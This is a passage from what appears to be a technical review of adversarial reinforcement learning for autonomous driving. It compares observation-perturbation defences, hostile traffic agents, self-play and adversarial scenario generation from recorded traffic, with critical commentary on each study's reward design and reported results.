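| Adversary and safety mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2022 method performed well under attack, but in dense traffic without an attack it crashed three times as often as SAC. Testing the two methods only under attack would not reveal this difference.

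The zeros in the last row are hard to attribute because the study has no run with the mask but without the adversary, and a rule that forbids risky actions could prevent most collisions by itself. The paper also does not specify whether the mask receives false distances during the attacked tests, although it gives the mask's input as s, the symbol for the true state. If the mask uses the true distances, it has information that a real sensor error would have corrupted.

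He and colleagues also tested the same policies, without further training, on merging from an on-ramp into dense traffic. Under attack, PPO merged successfully in 91% of drives, SAC in 94%, the 2022 method in 99% and the new method in 100%. These differences are much smaller than on the highway, so either merging was easier or the adversary was less effective in a scenario it hadn't trained on. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle in Noisy Highway Environments* instead addresses noisy observations by training several cars together with a curriculum of adversarial samples.

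He and colleagues also ran their policies on a real vehicle, a small low-speed robot, in an empty 8 by 8 metre laboratory space. The robot had to drive straight for 150 steps and received false observations from step 75. The group tested five policies per method. Under attack, the robot turned off course with all five SAC policies, four of the PPO policies, one trained with the 2022 method and none trained with the new method.

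The action probabilities suggest why. Both before and during the attack, the new policy gave one action a probability of practically 100% and each of the others less than one in a hundred million. Only a very large error would change which action it chooses. Such extreme probabilities are harmless in an empty room, but the test cannot show whether the policy would still react to a real obstacle.

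### An adversary paid only for collisions

Both left-turn studies compare their methods with defense-aware robust reinforcement learning (DARRL), which comes from He, Huang and Lv (2024), *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations*. This is a different paper from the similarly titled one that the same three authors published in *Engineering* that year. DARRL's attacker searches for false observations that cause safety violations such as collisions. The driving policy maximises the return while keeping within set limits how far an attack shifts its choices and how far the attack raises the expected safety cost.

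Fan and colleagues call their own method intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning (IGCARL). They train it in the traffic simulator SUMO on an unprotected left turn, in which the car crosses oncoming traffic that no signal stops. The policy sets only the car's acceleration, between −7.6 and 7.6 metres per second squared, and each drive lasts at most 30 steps.

Their case against a zero-sum adversary is that a driving reward also covers things like speed and comfort. An adversary that is paid for lowering the total may settle for a slow or jerky ride and never learn to cause a crash. Their own reward makes the point fairly well. At each step the policy receives

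v/15 − c,

where v is its speed and c is 1 for a collision and otherwise 0. At 13 metres per second it earns about 0.87 per step. A zero-sum adversary would lose that amount at every step, so it would gain a lot by bringing the car to a halt, where the reward is 0. A crash at 13 metres per second would give it 1 − 0.87 = 0.13 and, if the crash ends the drive, nothing more. To this adversary, a crash is worth hardly more than a stationary car.

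In IGCARL, the adversary's reward is c alone, so a crash gives 1 and a stationary car gives 0. The two rewards no longer cancel, which makes the game general-sum. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a crash ten steps ahead contributes about 0.90 to the adversary's return, so it can benefit from preparing a crash over several steps. The adversary first picks a target acceleration for the car, and an automatic search then finds a false observation within the budget that brings the policy's acceleration close to the target.

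Fan and colleagues consider this planning the main advance over DARRL, whose attacker optimises each step separately. In one drive they show in detail, SAC, DARRL and two other policies all collided around steps 15 to 20, after the effects of several steps of false observations had built up.

However, the experiments do not test the argument about rewards. Fan and colleagues trained no zero-sum version of IGCARL, and DARRL's attacker already aims at collisions, so comparing the two methods cannot show what the collision-only reward contributes. That reward is still a plausible design choice, though some researchers working with recorded traffic argue instead for an adversary that targets the policy's whole reward.

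### Two constraints and their prices

Training on false observations can spoil a policy's driving on true ones, much as full-strength steering errors did for some of Ma and colleagues' policies. IGCARL therefore maximises the return under two constraints. Write o for the true observation, o′ for the false one, a for the action that the policy would take on o, and π(o) for the acceleration it chooses:

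C1: average of Q(o, a) ≤ 0.01

C2: average of (π(o) − π(o′))² ≤ 0.01

Q is the adversary's estimate of its future reward. Because that reward is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, Q is roughly the chance of a crash, with later crashes counting slightly less. C1 reuses this estimate to keep the policy safe when its observations are true. C2 limits how much a false observation can change the acceleration. With acceleration scaled from −1 to 1, it permits a typical change of 0.1, or 0.76 metres per second squared.

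Each constraint has its own Lagrange multiplier, and training maximises

return − λ₁(C1 − 0.01) − λ₂(C2 − 0.01).

After each update, a multiplier changes by 0.00005 times the amount by which its constraint is exceeded, and it cannot drop below zero. The multipliers therefore grow slowly. If C1 stayed at 0.05, five times its limit, λ₁ would grow by 0.000002 per update. Training lasts 3,000 drives of up to 30 steps, so with one update per step and a starting value of zero, λ₁ would end at 0.18. The penalty for the violation would then be 0.18 × 0.04, or about 0.007, compared with a reward of 0.87 for a single step at normal speed. Under these assumptions C1 would have had little influence, so anyone who reproduces the method should record the multipliers during training.

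Fan and colleagues illustrate both constraints with scenes from a left turn. Without C1, the policy accelerates into the path of an approaching car, and without C2, a false observation turns safe braking into acceleration. They report no success rates for training with either constraint removed, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### Success rates that rise with the budget

In the tests, a drive succeeds if the car reaches its target lane without a collision. The table gives success rates in per cent over 200 drives.

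| Budget | SAC | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| 0.01 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 96.0 |
| 0.03 | 35.4 | 57.3 | 74.5 |
| 0.05 | 6.5 | 68.2 | 87.2 |

Fan and colleagues report that IGCARL improves the success rate by at least 27.9% over earlier methods. This is a relative gain, since success at a budget of 0.05 rises from 68.2% to 87.2%, or 19 percentage points. The figure also excludes the smallest budget, where IGCARL did slightly worse than both SAC and DARRL, although 200 drives are barely enough to detect differences that small. Ordinary training was good enough against small errors. Without an attack, IGCARL drove about 4% more slowly than the fastest policy.

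Oddly, both robust methods did better at 0.05 than at 0.03. The larger budget includes every false observation that the smaller one permits, so a perfect adversary would do at least as much damage with it. Chance might explain DARRL's result, since its success rate at 0.03 varied by 23 points either way, but it is a less likely explanation for IGCARL's, which varied by only 1.3.

Fan and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but it does not appear in the policies trained without an adversary, which got worse or stayed near zero as the budget grew. They may have trained a separate version of each robust policy for each budget, in which case the versions for 0.05 trained against stronger attacks and the rows of the table show results for different policies. Or they may have tested one policy at every budget. The adversary at 0.05 would then have missed attacks that the adversary at 0.03 had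 found, and IGCARL's true worst-case success at 0.05 could be no higher than 74.5%.

Three further tests went beyond the training conditions. In the first, Fan and colleagues altered five sample observations by up to 0.1, twice the largest training budget, in the direction to which each policy was most sensitive. IGCARL's action changed by at most 0.1. In the second, they added random noise of size 0.05, and IGCARL's action changed by at most 0.15, while DARRL's occasionally changed by more than 0.2. Neither test counted collisions, and a policy with steady actions in these tests can still fail under attack. TD3, another standard algorithm, was the steadiest of the other policies in the first test but succeeded in only 5% of drives against the learned adversary with a budget of 0.05.

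The third test changed the amount of traffic. At a budget of 0.05, IGCARL's lead over DARRL was about 10 percentage points, roughly half its lead in the training traffic. The paper gives the new arrival rates as 0.03 and 0.07 vehicles per second, compared with 0.5 in training. These are probably misprints for 0.3 and 0.7, the values in the group's next study, because the paper describes one setting as the denser and more dangerous of the two.

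### Five attacks in thirty steps

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, question whether the adversary should act at every step. Most of the danger in a left turn comes at a few moments, such as the decision to enter the oncoming lane. An adversary that interferes constantly leaves the policy with few true observations to learn from and may make it needlessly cautious. Their method, CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning), lets the adversary attack at most five steps in a drive of up to 30.

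The adversary now decides at each step whether to attack and which acceleration to aim for. It receives the true observation, the number of attacks it has left and the action the policy is about to take. As in IGCARL, its reward is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

Because attacks are limited, the adversary's choice of acceleration has no effect in at least 25 steps of a full drive, and the rewards that follow can't be used to judge that choice. Wei and colleagues therefore use only attacked steps to update the part of the network that chooses the acceleration, and use all steps to train the decision to attack. Removing the irrelevant steps reduces noise for the same reason as in Liu and Feng's proof about rare crashes.

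The policy has the reverse problem, because attacked steps make up at most a sixth of its experience in a full drive. A random batch of 64 steps would contain about 11 of them. CARRL stores attacked and ordinary steps in separate buffers and draws half of each batch from each buffer, so a batch contains 32 attacked steps.

CARRL also limits how much false observations may change the policy's action probabilities, and it calculates this change on attacked steps only. On other steps the true and reported observations are identical, so the change is zero and including those steps would lower the average. Suppose the change averages 0.3 on attacked steps, three times the limit of 0.1. Averaged over a full drive with five attacks, it would be 0.05, and the policy would appear to stay within the limit.

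Wei and colleagues trained each method from five random starts and tested every resulting policy in 500 drives. The table gives average success rates in per cent under sparse attacks, and speeds without an attack. SAC_Lag is SAC with a safety constraint but no adversary.

| Training | No attack | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 10.0 | 12.97 |
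| SAC_Lag | 96.3 | 68.0 | 48.2 | 38.7 | 12.68 |
| DARRL | 81.7 | 48.2 | 42.2 | 34.8 | 12.73 |
| CARRL | 100.0 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 61.3 | 10.98 |

Five well-timed false observations make PPO fail in more than 80% of drives, which supports the view that a few moments decide the outcome. CARRL's advantage is large and varied little between training runs. The headline figure, a collision rate at least 22.66% lower than any other method's, is in percentage points this time and refers to the largest budget, where CARRL collided in 38.7% of drives and SAC_Lag in 61.3%.

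The comparison with DARRL deserves less weight. Without any attack, DARRL succeeded in only 81.7% of drives in this study but 98.5% in the study by Fan and colleagues, which used the same simulator, manoeuvre and rate of arriving traffic. Its results evidently depend on how each study set it up. SAC_Lag, which was trained without an adversary, outperformed DARRL at every budget. Wei and colleagues did not compare their method with IGCARL, although Fan worked on both, so it is unknown which is better.

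CARRL also drove 15% more slowly than PPO, which Wei and colleagues describe as a trade-off in favour of caution. A slower car has more time to recover from a mistake, but it also spends longer in the path of oncoming traffic. The study did not include an ordinary policy with a speed limit of 11 metres per second, which would have shown how much of the gain came from slower driving alone.

The best evidence for training with sparse attacks comes from comparing CARRL with a variant whose training adversary could attack at every step. CARRL did better than this variant both without an attack and under sparse attacks. Under continuous attacks, CARRL had 26.83% fewer collisions but a 6.5% lower success rate, so more of its drives must have ended with neither a collision nor an arrival. If the two figures are percentage points, the share of such drives was about 33 points higher. CARRL's policy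 seems to have avoided many crashes under continuous attacks by failing to complete the turn in time.

In lighter traffic, CARRL's success rate was 26.5 to 41.5 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. In denser traffic, its success rate was close to 100% at a budget of 0.03 and still above 50% at 0.07.

Most of these defences limit how far an attack can change the policy's choice. According to *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024), such methods make successful attacks less likely, but performance drops significantly when an attack does succeed. Max-min training is robust but can be extremely conservative. The paper's alternative is to minimise an approximation of regret, roughly the return that the policy loses because of the attack. CARRL shows signs of both problems, since its policy is slow even without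 an attack and its success rate drops from 95.6% to 61.3% when the budget rises from 0.05 to 0.07.

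## Designing opponents among the other cars, from one to several

An adversary can also drive a neighbouring car. It then has no access to the policy's sensors or controls and can make the policy fail only by how it drives. ARC's lead car was such an adversary, but it could only speed up and brake, and the follower met one such car at a time. Studies with adversaries that can steer, sometimes several at once, suggest that cars rewarded only for crashes are poor opponents to train against. A rival approach, large-scale self-play among ordinary drivers, uses no adversary and has produced some of the best driving in simulation.

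### Four problems with hostile traffic

The easiest way for an opponent to make the policy fail is to ram the policy's car. If three opponents do this together, hardly any policy can escape, and the policy being trained learns nothing from the crash.

It can also be hard to tell which cars should receive the reward for a crash. Suppose one car brakes in front of the policy while another blocks the next lane, so the policy can neither stop in time nor swerve. Neither car would have caused the crash alone. If every car in the scene receives the reward, a third car far behind learns to repeat moves that had no effect. If only the braking car receives it, the blocking car does not learn to block the lane again.

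The reward is also sparse. It comes at the end of a drive, and a competent driver rarely crashes, so the adversaries may complete many drives without receiving any.

With several adversaries, freezing the driving policy no longer gives each one a stable environment to learn in, because the others are learning too. If one car learns to brake whenever its neighbour blocks the lane, braking stops being useful once the neighbour learns to do something else.

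### Teaching cars to defeat a rule-based driver

Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, proposed remedies for these problems. The method, FailMaker, surrounds a driver that follows fixed rules with cars that learn to make it fail. Because the driver never learns, FailMaker trains only the adversaries' side of the min-max game. It produces a set of failures that engineers can use to improve the rules by hand. Wachi notes that some of the techniques would also work with a driver that learns.

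To discourage ramming, each adversary has a journey of its own to complete. Its reward at each step is

r = r̂ + αr̄,

where r̂ is a personal reward for driving well, r̄ is the car's share of the reward for the driver's failure, and α sets how much that share counts. In the driving experiment, r̂ depends on keeping to the middle of the road and arriving quickly. A car that rams the driver spoils its own journey and loses personal reward.

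Wachi handles the changing environment with an existing algorithm, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). Each adversary chooses its actions from its own observations, but during training the network that estimates its return receives the observations and actions of every car, including the driver. When another car starts behaving differently, the network's inputs therefore include the new behaviour, so the resulting change in results is not unexplained.

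FailMaker also stores successful and failed drives in separate buffers, much as CARRL separates ordinary and attacked steps. In the simpler of two experiments, failed drives supplied half of each training batch for the first 2,500 drives and three quarters after that. This sampling probably makes the adversaries overestimate how often an attack succeeds, because a move that rarely leads to a crash appears in the batch mostly from drives where it did.

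### Dividing the reward between two cars

After a failure, FailMaker re-runs the drive with the driver and one adversary at a time. An adversary that makes the driver fail on its own is a class 1 contributor. FailMaker then tests the remaining cars in pairs to find class 2 contributors, and it can go on to larger groups. Ten adversaries need 10 re-runs for single cars, up to 45 for pairs and up to 120 for groups of three. Wachi argues that small groups are enough in practice, since traffic accidents usually involve only a few cars.

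With two adversaries, A and B, there are three possible results. If A can cause the failure alone and B cannot, A receives the whole reward. If each can cause it alone, both are class 1. If they can cause it only together, both are class 2.

The shares depend on how close each car came to the driver. At a distance d, a car's closeness is

g = exp(−βd).

The contributor that came closest, say A, receives a total reward of 1, spread over the drive in proportion to its closeness at each step. If G is the sum of A's closeness over the whole drive, then at each step

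A receives g_A / G, and B receives w × g_B / G,

where the weight w is 1 for class 1 and 0.9 for class 2. The table works this out for an invented drive of three steps, with β = 2 and both cars in class 2. The formulas leave it unclear whether w also applies to A, and the table assumes that it does not.

| Step | A's distance | A's closeness | A's reward | B's distance | B's closeness | B's reward |
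|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.301 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.819 | 0.62 | 0.4 | 0.449 | 0.31 |
| Total | | 1.322 | 1.00 | | 1.118 | 0.76 |

Both cars now receive some reward at every step and most of it near the crash, which makes the signal much less sparse.

Under this rule, an adversary can raise its share by lingering beside the driver. If B had stayed at a distance of 0.2 throughout, it would have received 1.37 in total, more than the car that came closest. Distance is also only a rough guide to cause, because a car that cuts across the driver's path and speeds away may do more harm than one that stays alongside. Wachi suggests headway or time to collision as alternatives.

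### How often the rule-based driver failed

Wachi tested the method in a simple two-dimensional world and in the 3D simulator AirSim. In the two-dimensional world, the driver heads for a goal and keeps away from anything nearby. In AirSim, the cars shared a two-lane, one-way coastal road, and a failure meant an accident or a very late arrival. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test drives in which the driver failed.

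| Adversaries' training | Simple, 1 car | Simple, 3 cars | Driving, 1 car | Driving, 2 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 2.4 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Failure reward only | 98.9 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Both rewards | 8.6 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Both, split buffer | 11.4 | 23.0 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Both, reward spread over steps | 60.8 | 74.3 | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| Both, spread reward, re-runs | 79.6 | 82.9 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
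| FailMaker (all of these) | 95.6 | 99.2 | 78.1 | 84.5 |

Adversaries trained only on the failure reward nearly always made the driver fail, but they also failed themselves in at least 98% of drives, because they rammed the driver. FailMaker's adversaries failed in no more than 3.4% of drives, about as often as cars with no hostile reward. In one AirSim drive, an adversary made the driver hit a rock without touching anything itself.

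Spreading the reward over the steps made the biggest difference. The evidence for the re-runs is less clear. Identifying which adversaries contributed to a failure should have changed nothing when there was only one, yet the driver's failure rate rose by 23 percentage points in AirSim. With two adversaries, where identifying contributors could matter, it rose by only 12.5 points. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of these gains, or the re-runs may have filtered out failures that did not happen a second time.

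### Retraining the driver against one hostile car

In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) train both the adversary and the driving policy on a simulated four-lane highway. They first train a policy among rule-based cars, then an adversary against that frozen policy, and finally a robust policy among cars driven by the adversary. The adversary receives a reward of 1 if only the policy's car crashes, 0.5 if both crash and −1 if only its own car crashes.

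This reward discourages ramming less than it may seem to, because an adversary that can ram reliably earns 0.5 each time. It should attempt a cleverer manoeuvre only if that works more than half the time, and the threshold is higher if a failed attempt might wreck its own car. Unlike Wachi's adversaries, it earns nothing for driving well.

In 100 test runs on a three-lane highway with adversarial traffic, the robust policy earned more reward and survived longer than the original. The two measures largely overlap, because the policy earns reward at every step it survives. Srinivasan and colleagues do not report collision rates, and they leave how to share reward among several adversaries to future work.

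Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, studied a harder setting, a T-junction in the CARLA simulator. Their method, MAD-ARL, uses two cars that drive from 84-by-84-pixel camera images and one adversary that turns left across the junction. They trained the two cars for 610 drives without an adversary, trained the adversary for 101 drives against one of them, and then retrained both cars for 306 drives with the adversary frozen.

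They compared two reward functions for the adversary. Both reward progress and speed, and add up to 0.1 per step for steering out of the lane or off the road. The collision-seeking version also adds 5 for hitting a car and 5 for hitting another object. The table shows results for the two cars over 50 test drives, before and after retraining.

| Adversary | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
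| Off-road | Rate of collision with cars | 0.55, 0.40 | 0.08, 0.07 |
| Off-road | Seconds to first collision | 13.8, 14.5 | 15.2, 14.2 |
| Collision-seeking | Rate of collision with cars | 0.19, 0.10 | 0.26, 0.39 |
| Collision-seeking | Seconds to first collision | 59.7, 28.0 | 92.1, 113.5 |

Retraining against the off-road adversary cut the collision rates by more than 80%, while retraining against the collision-seeking one raised them. Sharif and Marijan explain that the off-road adversary leaves the other cars enough room to learn to avoid a collision, but deliberate collisions usually give them no way to recover.

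The times to first collision complicate this result, because the rates measure how much of an average drive the errors take up, not how many drives contain a collision. Cars retrained against the off-road adversary still had their first collision after about 15 seconds, so they seem to have learned mainly to drive on afterward instead of staying stuck. Against the collision-seeking adversary, the first collision came much later than before, although the rates rose.

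Extra practice may account for some of the improvement. Retraining added 45% to the two cars' driving experience, and no cars in the study got the same extra practice without an adversary. One car's rate of steering off the road was 0.28 before any adversary appeared and 0.17 after retraining with the off-road adversary present, which suggests that its basic driving had also improved. The retrained cars faced only the adversary they had trained with, so the results do not show how they would cope with a new one.

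The off-road adversary caused more trouble than the car rewarded for collisions, though it is hardly an adversary in the strict sense. It drives fast and carelessly, but if its reward depends only on its own driving, as the paper's account suggests, it gains nothing when the other cars fail.

### Anticipating how the other cars will respond

In plain alternating training, each policy update treats the adversary as fixed. *Stackelberg Driver Model for Continual Policy Improvement in Scenario-Based Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead makes the policy the leader in a Stackelberg game, so it accounts for how the other cars will respond to its choice. The other cars are followers and respond to the current policy.

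The difference shows in a small example where the policy chooses a speed v and the other car chooses a level of aggression a. The policy's return is 4v − v² − av, and the other car's is av − a²/2. The other car's best response is therefore a = v, and the policy's best response to a fixed a is v = (4 − a)/2. Alternating between these responses settles at v = a = 4/3, where the policy's return is about 1.78. If the policy is the leader, it substitutes a = v before choosing, so its return becomes 4v − 2v², which peaks at 2 when v = 1. The leader drives more slowly because its choice accounts for the aggression that higher speed provokes.

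A neural network cannot solve for the other cars' best response exactly, so Niu and colleagues correct the policy's gradient to account for how that response would shift as the policy changes. In their main setting, they update the policy five times for every update to its opponents, and they begin with a policy that can already drive. The opponents' reward is the negative of the policy's, with a penalty for hitting one another.

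They tested the method in SUMO, on a three-lane highway with starting positions from recorded German traffic. The table gives the percentage of drives with a collision when five other cars surround the policy. "Own opponents" are the cars that learned alongside that policy.

| Training | Policy collides in ordinary traffic | Policy collides with own opponents | Own opponents collide with each other |
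|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic only | 12.4 | – | – |
| RARL | 57.0 | 6.5 | 93.6 |
| Plain alternation | 61.5 | 4.9 | 95.1 |
| Roles reversed, opponents lead | 80.3 | 24.9 | 71.2 |
| Stackelberg Driver Model | 15.7 | 13.4 | 68.6 |

The low crash rates for RARL and plain alternation against their own opponents are misleading, because those opponents crashed into each other in more than 93% of drives, ending the drive before they reached the policy. The policy crashed in nearly all the remaining drives. Excluding drives that its opponents ended themselves, the Stackelberg policy crashed in about 43%, compared with 76% for the policy from before the game against the same opponents.

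This is a real improvement against hostile traffic, but in ordinary traffic the Stackelberg policy had slightly more collisions than one trained without an adversary. A collision rate above 12% also shows that none of these policies drove well. In tests with only one opponent, the study reports collisions between opponents in up to 85.5% of drives, so this category must include other failures, perhaps leaving the road.

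Niu and colleagues also try to keep the opponents from becoming too aggressive by adding β times the policy's estimated return to the opponents' objective. The opponents' reward already contains the negative of the policy's reward, so the two should cancel at β = 1, and above 1 the opponents should start helping the policy. But opponents trained with β = 1 caused the most collisions for the original policy, in 36.3% of drives, and those trained with β = 2 caused almost as many. The code may differ from the printed formula, or the separately trained estimates may not cancel in practice. Anyone who uses this penalty should check what incentive it leaves the opponents with.

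### Rewarding an attacker for trying something new

Even a single adversary can get stuck repeating one successful attack and miss the policy's other weaknesses. *VCAT* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2024) addresses this in three junction scenarios with two cars each. The attacker learns to estimate the policy's future reward so that it can seek out states where that reward is low. It also receives a curiosity bonus. One network with fixed random weights turns each state into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is large in unfamiliar states.

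The table gives the percentage of drives in which each attacker caused the original policy to crash.

| Attacker | Crossing without signals | Right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting position | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.6 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| With estimate of policy's reward | 22.2 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| With estimate and curiosity | 83.4 | 23.8 | 46.0 |

The estimate alone hardly helped, but adding the curiosity bonus sharply raised the crash rate. The bonus might have worked just as well without the estimate, but Cai and colleagues did not test it alone, and it takes its input from the network that makes the estimate.

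Cai and colleagues then froze the attacker and trained the policy against it. The retrained policy avoided a crash in 89% to 97% of drives against an attacker trained with TD3, a different learning algorithm. This is better evidence than a test against the training adversary alone. However, they tested the policies from rival training methods only against VCAT's own attacker, so the success rates were not measured under the same attack. In easier drives, against cars with random starting positions, the retrained policy crashed 1% to 3% of the time, about as often as before.

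### Self-play without an adversary

In self-play, the learned policy also drives the other cars, and each car heads for its own destination. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, used this method on a far larger scale than the adversarial studies. In its simulator, Gigaflow, one network controls up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at a time, and none of them is rewarded for causing a crash. A full training run takes more than a trillion steps, compared with about half a million for MAD-ARL's three stages combined. The run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors, and costs under $8,000 at the quoted rate of less than $5 per million km.

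Gigaflow makes traffic dangerous by varying the drivers. It gives each one random weights for the parts of its reward, such as avoiding collisions and stopping at red lights, so some drivers run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Each driver observes only its own weights, so it has to be ready for reckless drivers nearby. Sisask and colleagues built a similar system for Tartu and found that drivers whose collision penalty was in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs of cars include such a driver.

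Gigaflow also tackles the rarity of useful experience more directly. It discards samples in which an action turned out about as well as the network expected, up to 80% of the total, so training concentrates on moments when the choice of action mattered. This filter raises the share of such moments, as an adversary does, but without changing the traffic.

A single Gigaflow policy beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. In Waymax, which starts its scenes from recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of them avoidable and attributed the rest to the other simulated cars or to scenes that began with a collision. Their best-known figure, 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from an easier test in which they set every simulated driver to prioritise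 safety and reduced the random errors in vehicle motion. It therefore measures how safely the policy drives among careful copies of itself rather than among hostile drivers.

### What self-play leaves for an adversary to do

A policy trained only with copies of itself may learn behaviour that works only among those copies. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between two cars driven by copies of one policy, one on a main road and the other coming from a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, and hiding the stop lines changed the outcome only once. The copies were deciding who went first without using the traffic rule. When the same policy drove among CARLA's own cars, it sometimes met an oncoming vehicle while overtaking, and both stopped and stayed there.

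Cornelisse and colleagues attribute this problem to drivers' need to coordinate, since many workable conventions differ from the ones human drivers follow. Self-play can produce strong play against any opponent in a zero-sum game such as chess, where players do not have to coordinate. The paper's self-play policy, trained without human data, collided in 1.0% of drives among its own copies but in 2.7% among replayed human drivers. An adversary would not necessarily solve this problem, because a car that tries to cause a crash does not follow human conventions either.

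Tests with unfamiliar partners can show how serious the problem is. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested its policies in recorded human traffic and alongside policies from separate training runs, and found that their advantage persisted in both.

Self-play may also matter less than Gigaflow's scores suggest. *CaRL* (2025) used the same learning algorithm with a thousandth of the data and no self-play, and scored 93.1 on nuPlan to Gigaflow's 93.8. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained among copies of itself with one trained only among recorded and rule-based cars, and found no consistent advantage for self-play. Both results come from benchmarks on which the best policies already score highly, so they may not reveal differences in rare, dangerous situations.

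More self-play eventually stops helping. *CounterPlay* (2026) started from a policy already trained with 100 billion steps of self-play. Another billion steps of ordinary training changed its score on a set of 1,000 interactive scenes by less than half a point. CounterPlay's own method goes back to a point before a failure, searches for a driving style that would have avoided it, and trains the policy on what it finds. With the same number of extra steps, this method scored 7.9 points higher than ordinary training. The remaining failures were mostly cars that kept giving way and ran out of time, and an adversary rewarded only for collisions would get no reward for finding those.

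Marvi and colleagues came closest to directly testing the addition of an adversary to self-play. They rewarded half of the cars for making their neighbours uncertain. The gain was much larger on an unfamiliar dataset than on scenes like those in training, so adversaries may still help where the policy has the least experience.

An adversary also remains useful for finding weaknesses that ordinary traffic does not expose. The humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies* learned through self-play but still lost most of their matches to a trained adversary. Gigaflow's three benchmarks and its long safety test include reckless drivers, rule-based cars and careful copies of the policy, but no car trained to exploit the finished policy.

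## Training against adversarial versions of recorded traffic

A policy trained on one lane change or one junction learns one road layout and a few ways traffic there can go wrong. In 2022 Ren and colleagues trained a policy for signalised intersections against an adversary, aiming to make it generalise. Most later work starts from recordings of real traffic, which supply hundreds of different layouts. The recordings usually come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, whose scenes each last nine seconds and give the positions of surrounding road users ten times a second.

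Each training cycle takes a recorded scene, replaces another car's future path with one that should make the current policy fail, and lets the policy drive and learn in the altered scene. The adversary chooses the whole path before the drive begins, and its car follows that path whatever the policy does. The adversaries in the single-scenario studies chose an action at every step, so they could react when the policy swerved. Fixed paths don't allow this, but they are easy to generate in large numbers.

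### Weighing danger against plausibility

Zhang and Li (2023), in *CAT* (closed-loop adversarial training), set the pattern for this work. Their method builds on motion prediction, in which a network trained on recordings lists the paths a car might take next and how likely each one is. As Mei and colleagues set out the rule, CAT scores each candidate path by multiplying three probabilities:

P(the path in natural traffic) × P(the policy's path in response) × P(a collision, given both paths)

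The candidate with the highest product of natural probability and collision probability becomes the attack. Suppose the network gives a neighbouring car a 60% chance of keeping its lane, which would lead to a collision 1% of the time. A tight cut-in has a natural probability of 5% and leads to a collision 40% of the time, while a U-turn into the policy's car has a natural probability of 0.01% and always leads to a collision. The products are 0.006, 0.02 and 0.0001, so CAT selects the cut-in. Including the natural probability keeps the traffic roughly natural without an explicit rule against U-turns.

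Zhang and Li tested CAT on hundreds of recorded scenes in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator. The resulting policies drove more safely on scenes held out from training, in both recorded and adversarial traffic.

CAT left three problems for later studies. It does not retrain the prediction network, so attacks that still work become harder to find as the policy improves. For example, if a dangerous path has a natural probability of 1%, a batch of 32 candidates contains it only 28% of the time. CAT also looks only for collisions, and it does not check whether the policy could have avoided them.

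### Keeping the adversary close to real traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* presents ADV-0, a method that uses the same max-min objective as RARL, except that the adversary chooses a probability distribution over another car's paths. Without a further limit, the adversary would pick the most damaging path, however unrealistic.

ADV-0 therefore limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the adversary's distribution and that of a traffic model trained on recordings. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a path's probability under the adversary to its probability under the traffic model, averaged over the adversary's paths. For example, if a car can only cut in or stay in lane, and it cuts in 5% of the time under the traffic model, an adversary that cuts in 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.02, and one that cuts in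 half the time has a divergence of 0.83. If the adversary can take a path to which the traffic model gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

In practice ADV-0 charges the adversary τ for each unit of divergence instead of enforcing a fixed limit. The best distribution for the adversary then has a simple form. If p₀(y) is the natural probability of path y and J(y) is the policy's expected return against it, then

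p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(−J(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each path keeps its natural probability, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy's return falls. The price τ is also called the temperature. A high temperature leaves the traffic nearly natural, and a low one concentrates it on the most damaging paths.

The limit applies to the distribution as a whole, so an individual attack can still be very unusual. The limit is also only as good as the traffic model. If the recordings contain no wrong-way drivers and the model assigns them almost no probability, the policy will hardly ever train against one.

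### Choosing among 32 candidates

Nobody can compute Z for every path a car might take. ADV-0 instead draws 32 candidates from its generator, estimates the policy's return against each, and picks candidate k with probability

exp(−J_k/τ) / (sum of exp(−J_j/τ) over all candidates).

The natural probability no longer appears in the formula because it has already influenced which candidates the generator proposed. For three candidates with estimated returns of 8, 5 and 2, the rule gives these probabilities:

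| Temperature | Return 8 | Return 5 | Return 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
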